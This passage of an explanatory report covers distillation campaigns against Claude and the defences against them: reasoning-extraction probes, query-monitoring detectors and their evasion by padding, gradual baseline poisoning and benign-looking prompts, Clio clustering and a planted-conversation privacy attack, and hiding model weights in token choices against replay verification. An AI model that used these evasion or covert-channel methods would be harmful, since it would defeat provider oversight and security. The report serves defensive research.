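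It is also harder to tell who is responsible when customers share a reseller's accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second group. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a link between two accounts may show only that they use the same reseller.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot went further by silently forwarding customers' questions for its Kimi model to Claude, showing the customers Claude's answers and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. The forwarded questions were as varied as any company's traffic because real people had written them. DeepSeek did the same with selected users.

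SenseTime left even less to detect. Its training data included conversations that other people had with Claude through intermediaries, which recorded and sold the text. Even perfect analysis of Anthropic's logs would show only those people's ordinary use, because the evidence of distillation would be in the sale, which happened elsewhere.

Distillers can also divide their requests among providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies do this to avoid detection at any single point, and that some intermediaries automatically hide details about the user. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, which partly offsets this, but sharing information works only if someone has kept the records. Anthropic describes a separate case, involving biology research, in which a platform hid what its users were asking by using a service that didn't retain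 their data. A provider that can't link the accounts may still have the text of the queries to analyse.

Investigating these campaigns exposed other people's secrets. Moonshot forwarded requests in which an engineer who thought he was using Kimi had included internal code and live passwords from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek forwarded credentials for a Russian government database. Users of both companies probably did not know that their data had reached Anthropic.

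### Protecting the reasoning

Because banned accounts are soon replaced, Anthropic has also tried to make each output less useful for training. Claude now provides a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's test of this measure. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

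The summaries raised the student's failure rate from 19.6% to 28.2%, but it still solved most of the problems. The share of distillation's benefit that they removed depends on how well the student did before training.

Distillers responded by trying to recover the full reasoning. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Claude rejected the vast majority, but the company then used the techniques that worked in a much larger campaign. Blocking almost every attempt isn't enough to stop this strategy, because even if only one technique in a thousand worked, 12,000 tests would be expected to find 12.

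Some techniques exploited the way Claude continues a conversation. Its API returns the full reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's program sends it back with the next message so that Claude can build on it. The customer can't read the encrypted text, but distillers found ways to make Claude reveal it, often by changing other parts of the conversation. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now prevents this by checking that the instructions, tools and messages that came before the reasoning haven't changed. If they have, the API returns an error, unless the customer has chosen to let it discard the reasoning and continue.

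Anthropic first applied the check to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, where it saw the most abuse. On its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check applies to everyone. Some models can also use reasoning only if it came from the same account or a linked one, which makes it harder for a distiller to continue with saved conversations after a ban.

Many honest developers edit conversations too. Their programs may summarise the early messages of a long discussion to shorten it, or add a tool halfway through. These developers now have to change how their programs do this or let Claude work without some of its earlier reasoning, which can significantly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Deleting a password from a conversation has also become more expensive, because all the reasoning produced after it first appeared must be deleted too, according to the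 developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*.

Another defence is a two-stage classifier that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. 许 reports that it wrongly flags less than 0.1% of harmless requests. Whether that is good enough depends on the size of the campaign. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, and the classifier catches 90% of extraction attempts and wrongly flags exactly 0.1% of harmless requests. About 97% of its alarms will be correct if three million of the requests are extraction attempts, but only about 4% if 5,000 are. Other leaks are hard to detect because they are rare events. Providers largely avoid this problem with large campaigns, but a distiller can bring it back by sending requests more slowly.

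Anthropic also sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since September 24 it has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block. The charges make it more expensive to test thousands of techniques, but a legitimate customer may also pay for a request that Anthropic blocked by mistake.

### What the 90 to 99% covers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) cites early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

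This is a large reduction, but the range is wide, since a distiller left with 10% of the reasoning it used to extract has ten times as much as one left with 1%. Anthropic can directly measure only the extraction it recognises, so the estimate is least certain for distillers that have learned to avoid detection. The figure also covers only reasoning, and final answers and summaries are still available to anyone with an account.

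Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Zhipu first tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up after the safeguards made its attacks less effective. It then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which its employees thought were less protected. Anthropic has therefore urged other providers to adopt similar defences.

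Model providers may have little incentive to stop distillers, who are paying customers. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens by refusing their business. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a more optimistic argument from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. In an April memo, he suggested that companies relying on distillation may be unable to maintain their models' abilities as defences improve. Better defences could stop these companies from collecting new outputs, but their models would keep what they have already learned.

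### The dispute over legitimacy

The companies that report these campaigns hold most of the evidence. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders can't check the payment records and request data behind them. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since the accused companies are competitors and it uses the campaigns to argue for stricter controls on advanced chip exports to China.

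The American agencies' advisory provides some support, since five of the six companies it names also appear in Anthropic's September report. Anthropic's report doesn't name the sixth, StepFun, but does name Xiaomi and SenseTime, which aren't on the advisory's list. The agreement is independent confirmation only to the extent that the agencies had their own evidence.

China's embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The accusation is that Chinese companies used false identities and stolen payment cards to get the model outputs. Distillation itself isn't in dispute, since Anthropic acknowledges that leading AI companies routinely use it on their own models.

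Accounts also differ on how much of China's progress distillation explains. The advisory calls distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic said in February that the companies' advances depended on it "in significant part". Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, made the weaker claim, quoted by Just Security, that it is "part of the reason" Chinese models have improved so quickly.

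To measure how much Claude's outputs affect a Chinese model's performance, someone would have to train the same model with and without them and compare the results. The number of exchanges isn't enough to determine this. Anthropic's programming test shows that good reasoning data can produce a capable student model, but not how well Qwen or Kimi would perform without data from Claude.

The companies' strongest argument that distillation is more than a commercial dispute is that a student model can acquire the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity even when its training data contained little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. Filtering out every dangerous answer would therefore not prevent a distilled model from gaining these abilities.

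Critics reply that American AI companies built their own models from other people's work, often without permission. The publishers suing OpenAI make this complaint about their articles. If training on someone's books can be fair use, as two California judges found in 2025, it is hard to argue that training on a chatbot's answers is wrong in itself. The stronger objection is to how the Chinese companies obtained the answers. LawAI similarly argues that governments should target illegitimate access to models instead of distillation, since poorly designed rules could harm American developers who use the same technique. Such a policy would clearly cover a network of fake accounts, but it would be harder to apply to a company that buys old conversations from a reseller and never contacts the model.

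## Finding a campaign from its queries alone

Anthropic linked many accounts used for distillation through shared payment methods, internet addresses and timing. A determined distiller can avoid leaving those links, but the provider still sees every query. If 50 apparently unrelated accounts all send maths problems, comparing their queries might expose a campaign that isn't visible in any single account.

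### One account at a time

Early detectors examined each customer separately. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) looks for attempts to copy image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. An attacker with few real pictures usually makes artificial pictures by altering earlier ones in controlled steps. PRADA measures how far each new picture is from the most similar earlier one that the classifier put in the same category. For ordinary customers these distances roughly follow a normal curve, while an attacker's tend to bunch around a few values. Once a customer has sent 100 pictures, PRADA tests how well the distances fit a normal curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

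On a classifier of handwritten digits, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 to 140 queries, with no false alarms. Both attacks began with 100 real pictures, so PRADA detected them soon after the artificial pictures started. On a classifier of traffic signs, catching one of the attacks required a stricter threshold, which also caused many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it drove closer.

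An attacker can defeat PRADA by splitting the queries among several accounts. An attack of 1,600 queries divided among 20 accounts leaves 80 for each, which is too few for the test to start. Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that enough accounts would get around their detector. They estimated that hiding an attack within one account would take three to ten dummy queries for every useful one, so splitting costs less where accounts are cheap.

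PRADA also depends on how attackers of its time made their queries. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to later attacks that use natural images. The original method also performed poorly on text when *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied it to language-model queries, flagging 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers.

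### Comparing this week's queries with last month's

Liu and colleagues proposed testing a whole window of traffic instead, whichever accounts it comes from. A small language model turns each query into a vector, so that queries with similar meanings have similar vectors. The detector then compares 1,500 new queries with batches of past queries, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

discrepancy = average similarity within the new window + average similarity within the past batch − 2 × average similarity between the two.

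Suppose there are only two topics, and two queries have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't. Past traffic was half coding and half writing, and the new window is 60% coding. The average similarity is 0.52 within the new window, 0.50 within the past batch and 0.50 between them, so the discrepancy is 0.02. If the new window were 55% coding, the shift would be half as large, but the discrepancy would fall to a quarter of its size, 0.005.

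To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and took the value that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. They needed no examples of attacks. In use, the detector averages the discrepancy between the new window and 20 past batches. This smooths out chance variation, so only 0.3% of harmless windows raised an alarm, instead of 5%. With a single past batch, the rate was 5.3%.

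They tested the detector on 14 pairs of attack queries and normal queries, drawn from four methods of copying language models. It caught 59% of windows in which 5% of the queries came from an attack, 94% when the share was 10%, and 100% when it was 25%. This steep rise is consistent with the expected discrepancy, which grows with the square of the attack's share. At 5%, the expected discrepancy is 1/400 of what it would be in a window that contained only attack queries.

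For a service that receives ten million queries a day, a 5% share is 500,000 queries. Alibaba's busiest day, at nearly three million queries, would have been well above that. Moonshot's forwarded customer requests averaged about 30,000 a day, or 0.3%, far below any share Liu and colleagues tested.

An attacker can also choose queries that look more like ordinary traffic. In one test this lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive also fell, from 76% to 67%. Guessing gets about half right.

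### Why false alarms rose on real traffic

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested a version of this detector on WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations. Khilar set the threshold from the preceding eight weeks, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%.

Liu and colleagues drew their harmless test windows from the same pool of queries they used to set their threshold, so the two differed only by chance. Real users ask about different things from one week to the next. A test on thousands of queries is sensitive enough to detect that change, but it can't distinguish a harmless cause, such as a new school term, from a new campaign. As with the membership tests, a larger sample makes this problem worse.

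The number of active accounts also varied from week to week. One person's queries tend to resemble each other, so a window of queries from 100 people fluctuates more than one from 300, and a threshold that suits one week may be too low for another. Khilar's version also used somewhat different settings from the original, so it isn't an exact replication. When Khilar adjusted the threshold afterwards to give 1% false alarms on the test weeks, the detector still caught 58% of campaigns that used one set of maths problems. A provider couldn't set its threshold this way, because it wouldn't have the future weeks' queries.

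### Fifty accounts in a real chat log

For the main experiments, Khilar treated each internet address in the log as an account and replaced 50 accounts a week with members of a simulated campaign. Each member sent about as many queries as a typical user, and together they sent about 1,640 a week. Khilar designed the detectors using 24 test weeks, then fixed every setting and ran the detectors once on 17 later weeks.

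The detectors first summarise the topics of each account's queries and measure how those topics deviate from the previous four weeks of traffic. They then look for a group of accounts that deviate together, and score how concentrated the group's queries are on a topic. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught at most 1% of the campaigns in the first 24 weeks.

An attacker can counter this by padding each account's queries with ordinary ones. Suppose an account that sends only maths problems deviates from normal traffic by four units in the direction of maths. Replacing half its queries with ordinary ones reduces the deviation to about two. A student who asks only about chemistry might deviate by five, so a detector that gives more weight to large deviations would focus on the student. But the padded accounts all still deviate towards maths, and the student deviates in a different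 direction. Khilar therefore built a second detector that ignores the size of the deviations and compares only their directions. A third version did the same but scored up to 20 candidate groups and kept the highest score.

These are the results for the 17 later weeks, in groups of up to 252 accounts:

| How the detector chooses a group | Simple maths campaigns caught | Padded campaigns caught | False alarms |
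|---|---|---|---|
| Size and direction of deviations | 86% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Direction only | 100% | 57% | 1.9% |
| Direction only, best of up to 20 groups | 97% | 0% | 1.9% |

The third detector did badly on padded campaigns because searching more groups also produces higher scores among ordinary users, which raises the threshold. The direction-only detector caught between 50% and 57% of padded campaigns when Khilar repeated the test with different random draws. It caught 96% when it examined all of a week's active accounts together.

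A false-alarm rate of 1.9% a week amounts to about one false alarm a year. But 17 weeks is a small sample, and the conditions favoured the detectors because the 50 accounts made up more than a tenth of the population in each of these tests. On a service with 100,000 accounts, they would make up 0.05%.

Campaigns on a broad range of subjects were also much harder to find. In the first 24 weeks, the detector that uses both size and direction caught 93% of maths campaigns and 62% of coding campaigns, but only 1% of those that used a general set of instructions.

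### The benign-coordination barrier

A monitor that looks for the most coordinated group of accounts will always find one, because ordinary users coordinate too. A class of students may all ask about the same homework, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. Khilar calls this benign coordination. The monitor can detect a campaign only if it scores higher than the ordinary group that looks most coordinated that week.

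This sets a threshold that Khilar calls the benign-coordination barrier. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, it is the score that the most distinctive ordinary group exceeds in only 1% of weeks. A provider can measure it without having seen a campaign. The barrier also changes over time. In the first set of weeks, the strongest shared pattern among accounts was 1.14 times as strong as when Khilar shuffled the queries between accounts, and in the later weeks it was 2.22 times as strong.

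Some campaigns can't be told apart from ordinary users at all. Suppose a group of real users sometimes behaves exactly as the campaign would, so that its queries follow the same probabilities, or the same "law". If the group's appearance doesn't depend on what everyone else is doing, then for any test based on queries,

chance of catching the campaign ≤ false-alarm rate ÷ share of weeks in which such a group appears.

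If students behave this way in one week out of five and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. Any test that caught the campaign more often would also flag the students too often. The formula places no limit on detection if students behave this way in 1% of weeks or fewer.

Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, which may be a case of this kind because real people wrote the questions. Khilar didn't simulate such a campaign but notes that it might still leave traces. For example, an account that mixes many people's conversations could jump between subjects more often than a single person would, and a company that forwards only the hardest questions would produce an unusual selection.

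### A small difference buys time

A provider can eventually detect a campaign that differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, if the campaign continues and the weekly scores are independent. By Wald's rule, the average wait is roughly the evidence required divided by the relative entropy between weeks with and without the campaign. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the provider needs ln(100), or 4.6 nats, of evidence. If each week supplies 0.5 nats, that takes about nine weeks. Halving the campaign's difference from ordinary traffic roughly quadruples the wait, to 37 weeks.

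Wald's rule requires the provider to know both distributions, so Khilar also used an e-process, which requires only the rank of each week's score among past scores. Using ranks limits how much evidence one week can add. With 320 past scores, even a record high score adds only 2.24 nats. Two such weeks add 4.48, just short of the 4.6 required, so even the most blatant campaign takes three weeks to flag. In return, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs. A simpler rule that raised an alarm the first time a weekly score crossed its threshold was faster, but it gave a false alarm within 16 weeks about a quarter of the time.

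Khilar also calculated which campaign would be hardest to detect. It consists of prompts that real users have sent, with a slightly higher share of useful ones. In the chat log, 1.48% of ordinary queries were about the kind of maths the campaign wanted. Over twelve weeks of 1,640 queries each, the accounts would send 19,680 queries, of which about 291 would be useful even if they behaved like everyone else. The number they could add without giving the provider enough evidence for an alarm is about

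√(2 × 0.0148 × 0.9852 × 19,680 × ln(100)) ≈ 51.

This is the square-root law from research on hidden messages.

The figure of 51 assumes that the monitor starts with a list of accounts to watch, which a real monitor wouldn't have. If the distiller's accounts pose as users who are mainly interested in maths, the monitor has to detect an excess of such users. Khilar estimated that about 14 posing accounts could go unnoticed among 100,000 over twelve weeks. At the rate in the experiment, those 14 accounts would send about 5,500 queries, so the limit depends heavily on what information the monitor already has.

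### Where the detectors failed

Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms near the intended rate when the campaign's accounts made up 2.5% or less of the population. In one series of tests, the size-and-direction detector caught every campaign at a share of 20% but none at 0.5%. It failed in large populations because it no longer picked out the right accounts to score. When Khilar gave the scoring step the campaign's true list of accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size.

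Searching up to 20 groups mostly solved this problem, but only when Khilar set the threshold with knowledge of the test data. With a threshold that a provider could set, the false-alarm rate was 5% at best. These populations also combined accounts from different weeks, which removes much of the coordination among real users, so detection could be even harder on a real service.

A campaign that grows gradually can distort the detectors' baseline for normal traffic. When one built up over the eight weeks before the test, the direction-only detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%, and the 20-group version's fell from 89% to zero. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that only 1% of past windows exceeded. Once the campaign is present in more than 1% of those windows, its scores determine the threshold. Keeping more history doesn't solve this. In one test, keeping an old,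 untouched sample of traffic for comparison raised detection from 12% to 44%, but the false-alarm rate rose to 5.2%.

Liu and colleagues saw a related failure when 5% of their supposedly harmless past queries came from an attack. The detector used this mixture as its baseline for normal traffic, so it flagged 63% of harmless windows and almost none of the windows in which 5% of queries came from the attack.

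Honest customers can also look like distillers. Companies often run standard tests on a model before buying access to it. When Khilar simulated a customer who ran a maths test from three or ten accounts, the size-and-direction detector flagged that customer in 79 to 80% of the first set of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation. It also caught campaigns using school problems written by people more often than those using generated ones. The detector responds to a group of accounts that concentrate on a subject ordinary users seldom ask about, whatever their purpose.

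An alarm is therefore more useful as a lead for a human reviewer than as grounds for a ban. When the size-and-direction detector raised an alarm about a campaign, 94 to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. But it flagged only 12 to 31% of the campaign's accounts, so banning them would leave most of the campaign running.

### What a hidden campaign learns

A campaign that escapes detection may still fail if its queries teach the student model little. To measure this, Khilar trained a model with 360 million parameters on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected. The model initially solved 3.5% of a set of school maths problems. After training on 3,000 queries from a simple, detectable campaign, it solved 10.4 percentage points more.

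No campaign that evaded every detector achieved more than 42% of that gain. The best one gained 4.4 points. It used another model to rewrite maths problems in the style of real users, then kept a selection that matched real users' questions as closely as possible. Few of the rewrites were convincing, so the selection was equivalent to only about 151 distinct problems. A campaign made entirely from real users' prompts gained 2.2 points.

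This is weak evidence that hiding carries a large penalty in general. The test set had 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems. Khilar trained only two copies of the student for each result, took the answers from existing datasets instead of a live teacher, and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write the imitations. A leading model would probably imitate users much better, and a company that forwards its own customers' questions doesn't need to imitate anyone.

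Mixing in ordinary prompts also doesn't hurt the student's training if the student already has most of the skill. A different model gained 9.8 points from 100 maths prompts and no more from 900, which suggests that it was only learning how to format its answers. Adding ordinary prompts made no measurable difference to its score.

The direction-only detector usually caught simple campaigns in the first week, but by then the student would already have gained about 8.8 points. If the provider waited three weeks for the stronger guarantee of an e-process, the student would have gained about 12.7 points. Detection can stop a campaign that needs months of queries, but a narrow skill may leak before the provider has enough evidence to act.

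### Adding a few known accounts

Query monitoring works much better if the provider can identify even part of a campaign by other means, such as a shared payment card. Khilar assumed that the provider already knew 30% of the campaign's accounts (15 of 50), and added the 50 accounts whose queries deviated in the direction most similar to that of the known accounts. This recovered 96 to 100% of the campaign in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where the campaign's share was between 2% and 0.5% and no detector worked reliably from queries alone. Khilar also assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, and again set the thresholds with knowledge of the test data.

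A provider can also run an experiment by slowing down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks. If other accounts become busier in exactly those weeks, the two sets are probably sharing work. Because the provider picks the weeks at random, a distiller can't corrupt the comparison in advance. In simulations, this exposed every campaign that moved its work to other accounts, but it also flagged 82 to 98% of honest teams that did the same when their service slowed down. The test took twelve weeks and would also have slowed service for any innocent customers in the suspicious group.

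### Summaries of millions of conversations

Some providers already look for patterns across conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to study how people use Claude. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, and another model writes a title and description for each group. For research, the system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the descriptions without reading the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

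Anthropic also runs Clio to find misuse. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and banned them. Clio also exposed accounts that used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some campaigns that a search for matching text would have missed.

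These cases show that the approach can find real campaigns, but Tamkin and colleagues don't report how many it missed. They acknowledge that it isn't useful for rare behaviour and can't prove that a pattern is absent. They also don't let the system ban anyone automatically, and staff review a suspicious group before acting because ordinary users form groups too. Khilar recommends human review for the same reason.

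### The privacy cost

Clio's privacy protections also limit what it can detect. Discarding small groups would hide a small campaign, and a provider can't ban an account if it doesn't know which account a summary came from. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it therefore turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts.

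Even the protected summaries may leak. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones. The attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with the target's and to influence the group's description. Knowing only the target's age, sex and one symptom, the attacker recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. The success rate fell as the number of other conversations grew, and the automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

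The risk depends partly on who sees the summaries. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups use the system, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each, and published the resulting summaries. It hired a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the summaries. The team identified nobody in two weeks of trying, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

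Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because an outsider wouldn't know when a study was taking place or what question it addressed, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample from an enormous amount of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers and people they know could learn these details in advance, and that malicious groups have reportedly sent Claude millions of messages. Anthropic's own reports on distillation support the last point. But Annamalai and colleagues' attack worked on a local copy, and nobody has shown that it would work on the live system.

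Pooling also requires stored records, but many businesses insist on zero data retention, which means that the provider keeps no record of their prompts and replies. Anthropic excluded some of these customers from Clio's safety analysis. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring businesses that used its most capable models to let it keep their data for at least 30 days to look for patterns of misuse. It dropped the requirement less than three months later, after customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under its replacement plan, businesses would keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud companies.

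OpenAI, by contrast, was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with some customers in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning, while the customer keeps its zero-retention terms.

Monitoring each customer's interactions separately could expose someone who splits a harmful task into many innocent requests. It would be less useful against a campaign spread over hundreds of supposed customers, because each would have to look suspicious on its own. To find such a campaign, the provider needs information it can compare across customers. Khilar's detectors use only a numerical summary of each account's topics, which suggests that the full text isn't necessary. A provider could keep the summaries and delete the conversations,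 but the summaries would still record what each customer had asked about, and a reviewer would have no text to check before deciding whether a distiller or a class doing homework had triggered an alarm.

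## Model weights hidden in the text a server returns

An intruder who controls the server that runs a model already has its weights and only needs a way to get them out, whereas copying the model through distillation requires training a new one on its answers. The provider can block most routes, but the server must keep sending text to customers. The intruder can hide data in the server's choice among plausible tokens, so that each reply still reads normally. The provider can therefore limit how much data leaves this way, but can't stop it entirely.

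### Channels that have to stay open

Computer scientists have known about this problem for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the program passing the data to its owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program can still encode data in, for example, the bill its owner has to receive. A standard form of bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To eliminate it, Lampson suggested that the customer or a trusted intermediary work out the correct bill from published specifications. Customers willing to accept some leakage could more easily limit its rate instead.

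In 1985, the US Department of Defense put numbers on this idea in its criteria for secure computer systems. The section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes a hidden channel's rate as high if it exceeds 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Under the guideline, rates below one bit per second are acceptable in most settings, and operators should be able to audit channels that may exceed one bit every ten seconds. At one bit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

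AI companies have adopted a similar approach. In May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had set preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The weights are so large that a thief would have to send an unusual amount of data, which the company could notice and block. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until stealing the weights undetected is very difficult, even for someone who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

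The research organisation RAND grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), a system can probably stop amateurs at SL1, most opportunistic professionals at SL2, and criminal syndicates or insiders at SL3. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the institutions with the strongest hacking abilities, and SL5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names SL4 in its recommendations for the industry.

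Limits on outgoing data are least useful against weights hidden in replies. If customers receive a terabyte of text a day, the provider can't set the limit below a terabyte without cutting off some of them, so it has to reduce how much hidden data each reply can carry.

### Replaying the server's work

Rinberg and colleagues proposed a defence called replay verification, which resembles Lampson's recalculated bill. The provider logs each prompt, the reply and the random seed used to generate it. A separate, trusted server then uses the same model and seed to work out what the first server should have written.

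The seed is a number from which a program generates all its random choices. Suppose a model gives "however" and "but" a probability of 50% each. The server uses the seed to generate a number between 0 and 1, and picks "however" if the number is below 0.50 and "but" otherwise. If the number is 0.37, a server that committed to the seed in advance must pick "however", although a reader would find either word equally plausible.

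Replaying outputs with the same seed makes tampering much easier to detect. To raise the share of "however" from 50% to 52%, a server must return it in at least 2% of outputs where the seed would have produced "but". Someone who only counts words needs about 8,600 outputs to detect the change. Someone who replays each output exactly would find the first wrong word after about 50 outputs on average. Replay also works against a server that perfectly imitates the distribution of ordinary text, which no test on the text alone could detect.

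In practice, replays aren't exact because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing at once. In the example, rounding might move the boundary between the two words from 0.500 to 0.501. An honest server and the replay would then disagree whenever the random number fell between those values, or 0.1% of the time. A test with an error rate of 0.1% needs about 170 outputs to tell a 2% mismatch rate from a 0.1% mismatch rate, still far fewer than 8,600.

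To measure this noise, Rinberg and colleagues sent GPT-4o mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. At about 95% of points, all the replies that had been identical so far had the same next token. When the researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware, the figure was 99.8%.

The trusted server reads the prompt and the reply that the customer received, and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position, given the text before it. It doesn't generate its own reply for comparison because one different token can change everything a model writes afterwards. A model can check the whole reply in a single pass, typically processing text 3 to 10 times as fast as when it writes.

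The provider can also check a random sample of replies. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100.

### How much can still get through

For each token in a reply, the trusted server estimates how likely an honest server was to produce it, given the seed and normal rounding differences, and flags tokens that score below a threshold. To avoid being flagged, an intruder must choose among the tokens that pass. If only one token passes, the choice carries no information, and if two pass, it carries at most one bit. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left the choice open for about 2% of tokens. With two options at each of those positions and one everywhere else, the intruder could hide at most 0.02 bits per token on average.

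In practice, about 0.1% of one model's honest tokens received the worst possible score. The researchers therefore split low-scoring tokens into "suspicious" ones, which were still among the model's top few choices before the random draw, and "dangerous" ones, which weren't. A suspicious token from the top eight can carry at most three bits, so a provider can tolerate a few of these and still limit the leak.

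The method was tested on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The test calculated the most data any attack could hide without producing tokens the provider would reject, but no attack was run. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this limit was less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity.

The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times lower. The paper describes the results only as having a "minimal" rate, but its graphs show false alarms in percent, so the intended figure is probably 0.01%.

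Even the lower false-alarm rate, 0.01% per token, is too high for a provider to treat every flagged token as an attack, because about 5% of honest 500-token replies would contain at least one false alarm. At 1% per token, almost every such reply would.

Limiting hidden data to 0.5% of the server's traffic makes theft 200 times slower. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for a one-terabyte model and about a terabyte of traffic each day, the limit would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200. The provider would have more time to find the intruder, and the model might lose much of its value before the theft was complete.

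But the comparison seems to be with a server that uses the full capacity of every token, about 16 bits. Such a server would send gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. Half a percent of 16 bits is 0.08 bits per token. If an intruder could otherwise hide one bit per token in readable text, the limit would slow the theft only about twelvefold.

The calculation also favors the attacker by assuming that the receiver knows the seed and the model's probabilities, and that the sender can use every available choice without waste. Real leaks would probably be slower. However, an intruder working with an outside customer could look for prompts that allow more choices than the ordinary ones in the test. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how large this effect would be.

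### What the provider has to trust

Replay verification moves the security problem from the main server to a smaller trusted server that is easier to protect. The trusted server doesn't have to be fast or answer customers, so a provider can run it on isolated hardware and let it send out only its verdicts. If an intruder takes over this server too, its verdicts can't be trusted.

The logs must also be accurate, because an intruder who could send the customer one reply and record another would pass every check. The provider's choice of which replies to check must be unpredictable, or the intruder could hide data only in replies that won't be checked. The provider must also prevent the intruder from influencing the seeds. Someone who could keep trying seeds until one produced a reply that encoded the right data would never cause a mismatch.

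The limit covers only data carried in the text itself, not stolen backups, stolen hardware or data hidden in the timing of replies. These need separate defences, and Anthropic has added goals for the physical security of its datacenters to its security roadmap.

Many providers speed up their models by having a smaller one draft several tokens for the large model to accept or reject. Rinberg and colleagues didn't test their method on such systems. Some of these systems accept any draft token that is likely enough, which could leave more token choices open and let the text carry more hidden data.

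A bug or a wrong setting can also cause a check to fail, so a failed check does not prove theft. Rinberg and colleagues consider finding such bugs a further benefit of the system. After a failure, the provider can generate the reply again, slow down the affected accounts or take the machine out of service for inspection.

### A score that survives constant checking

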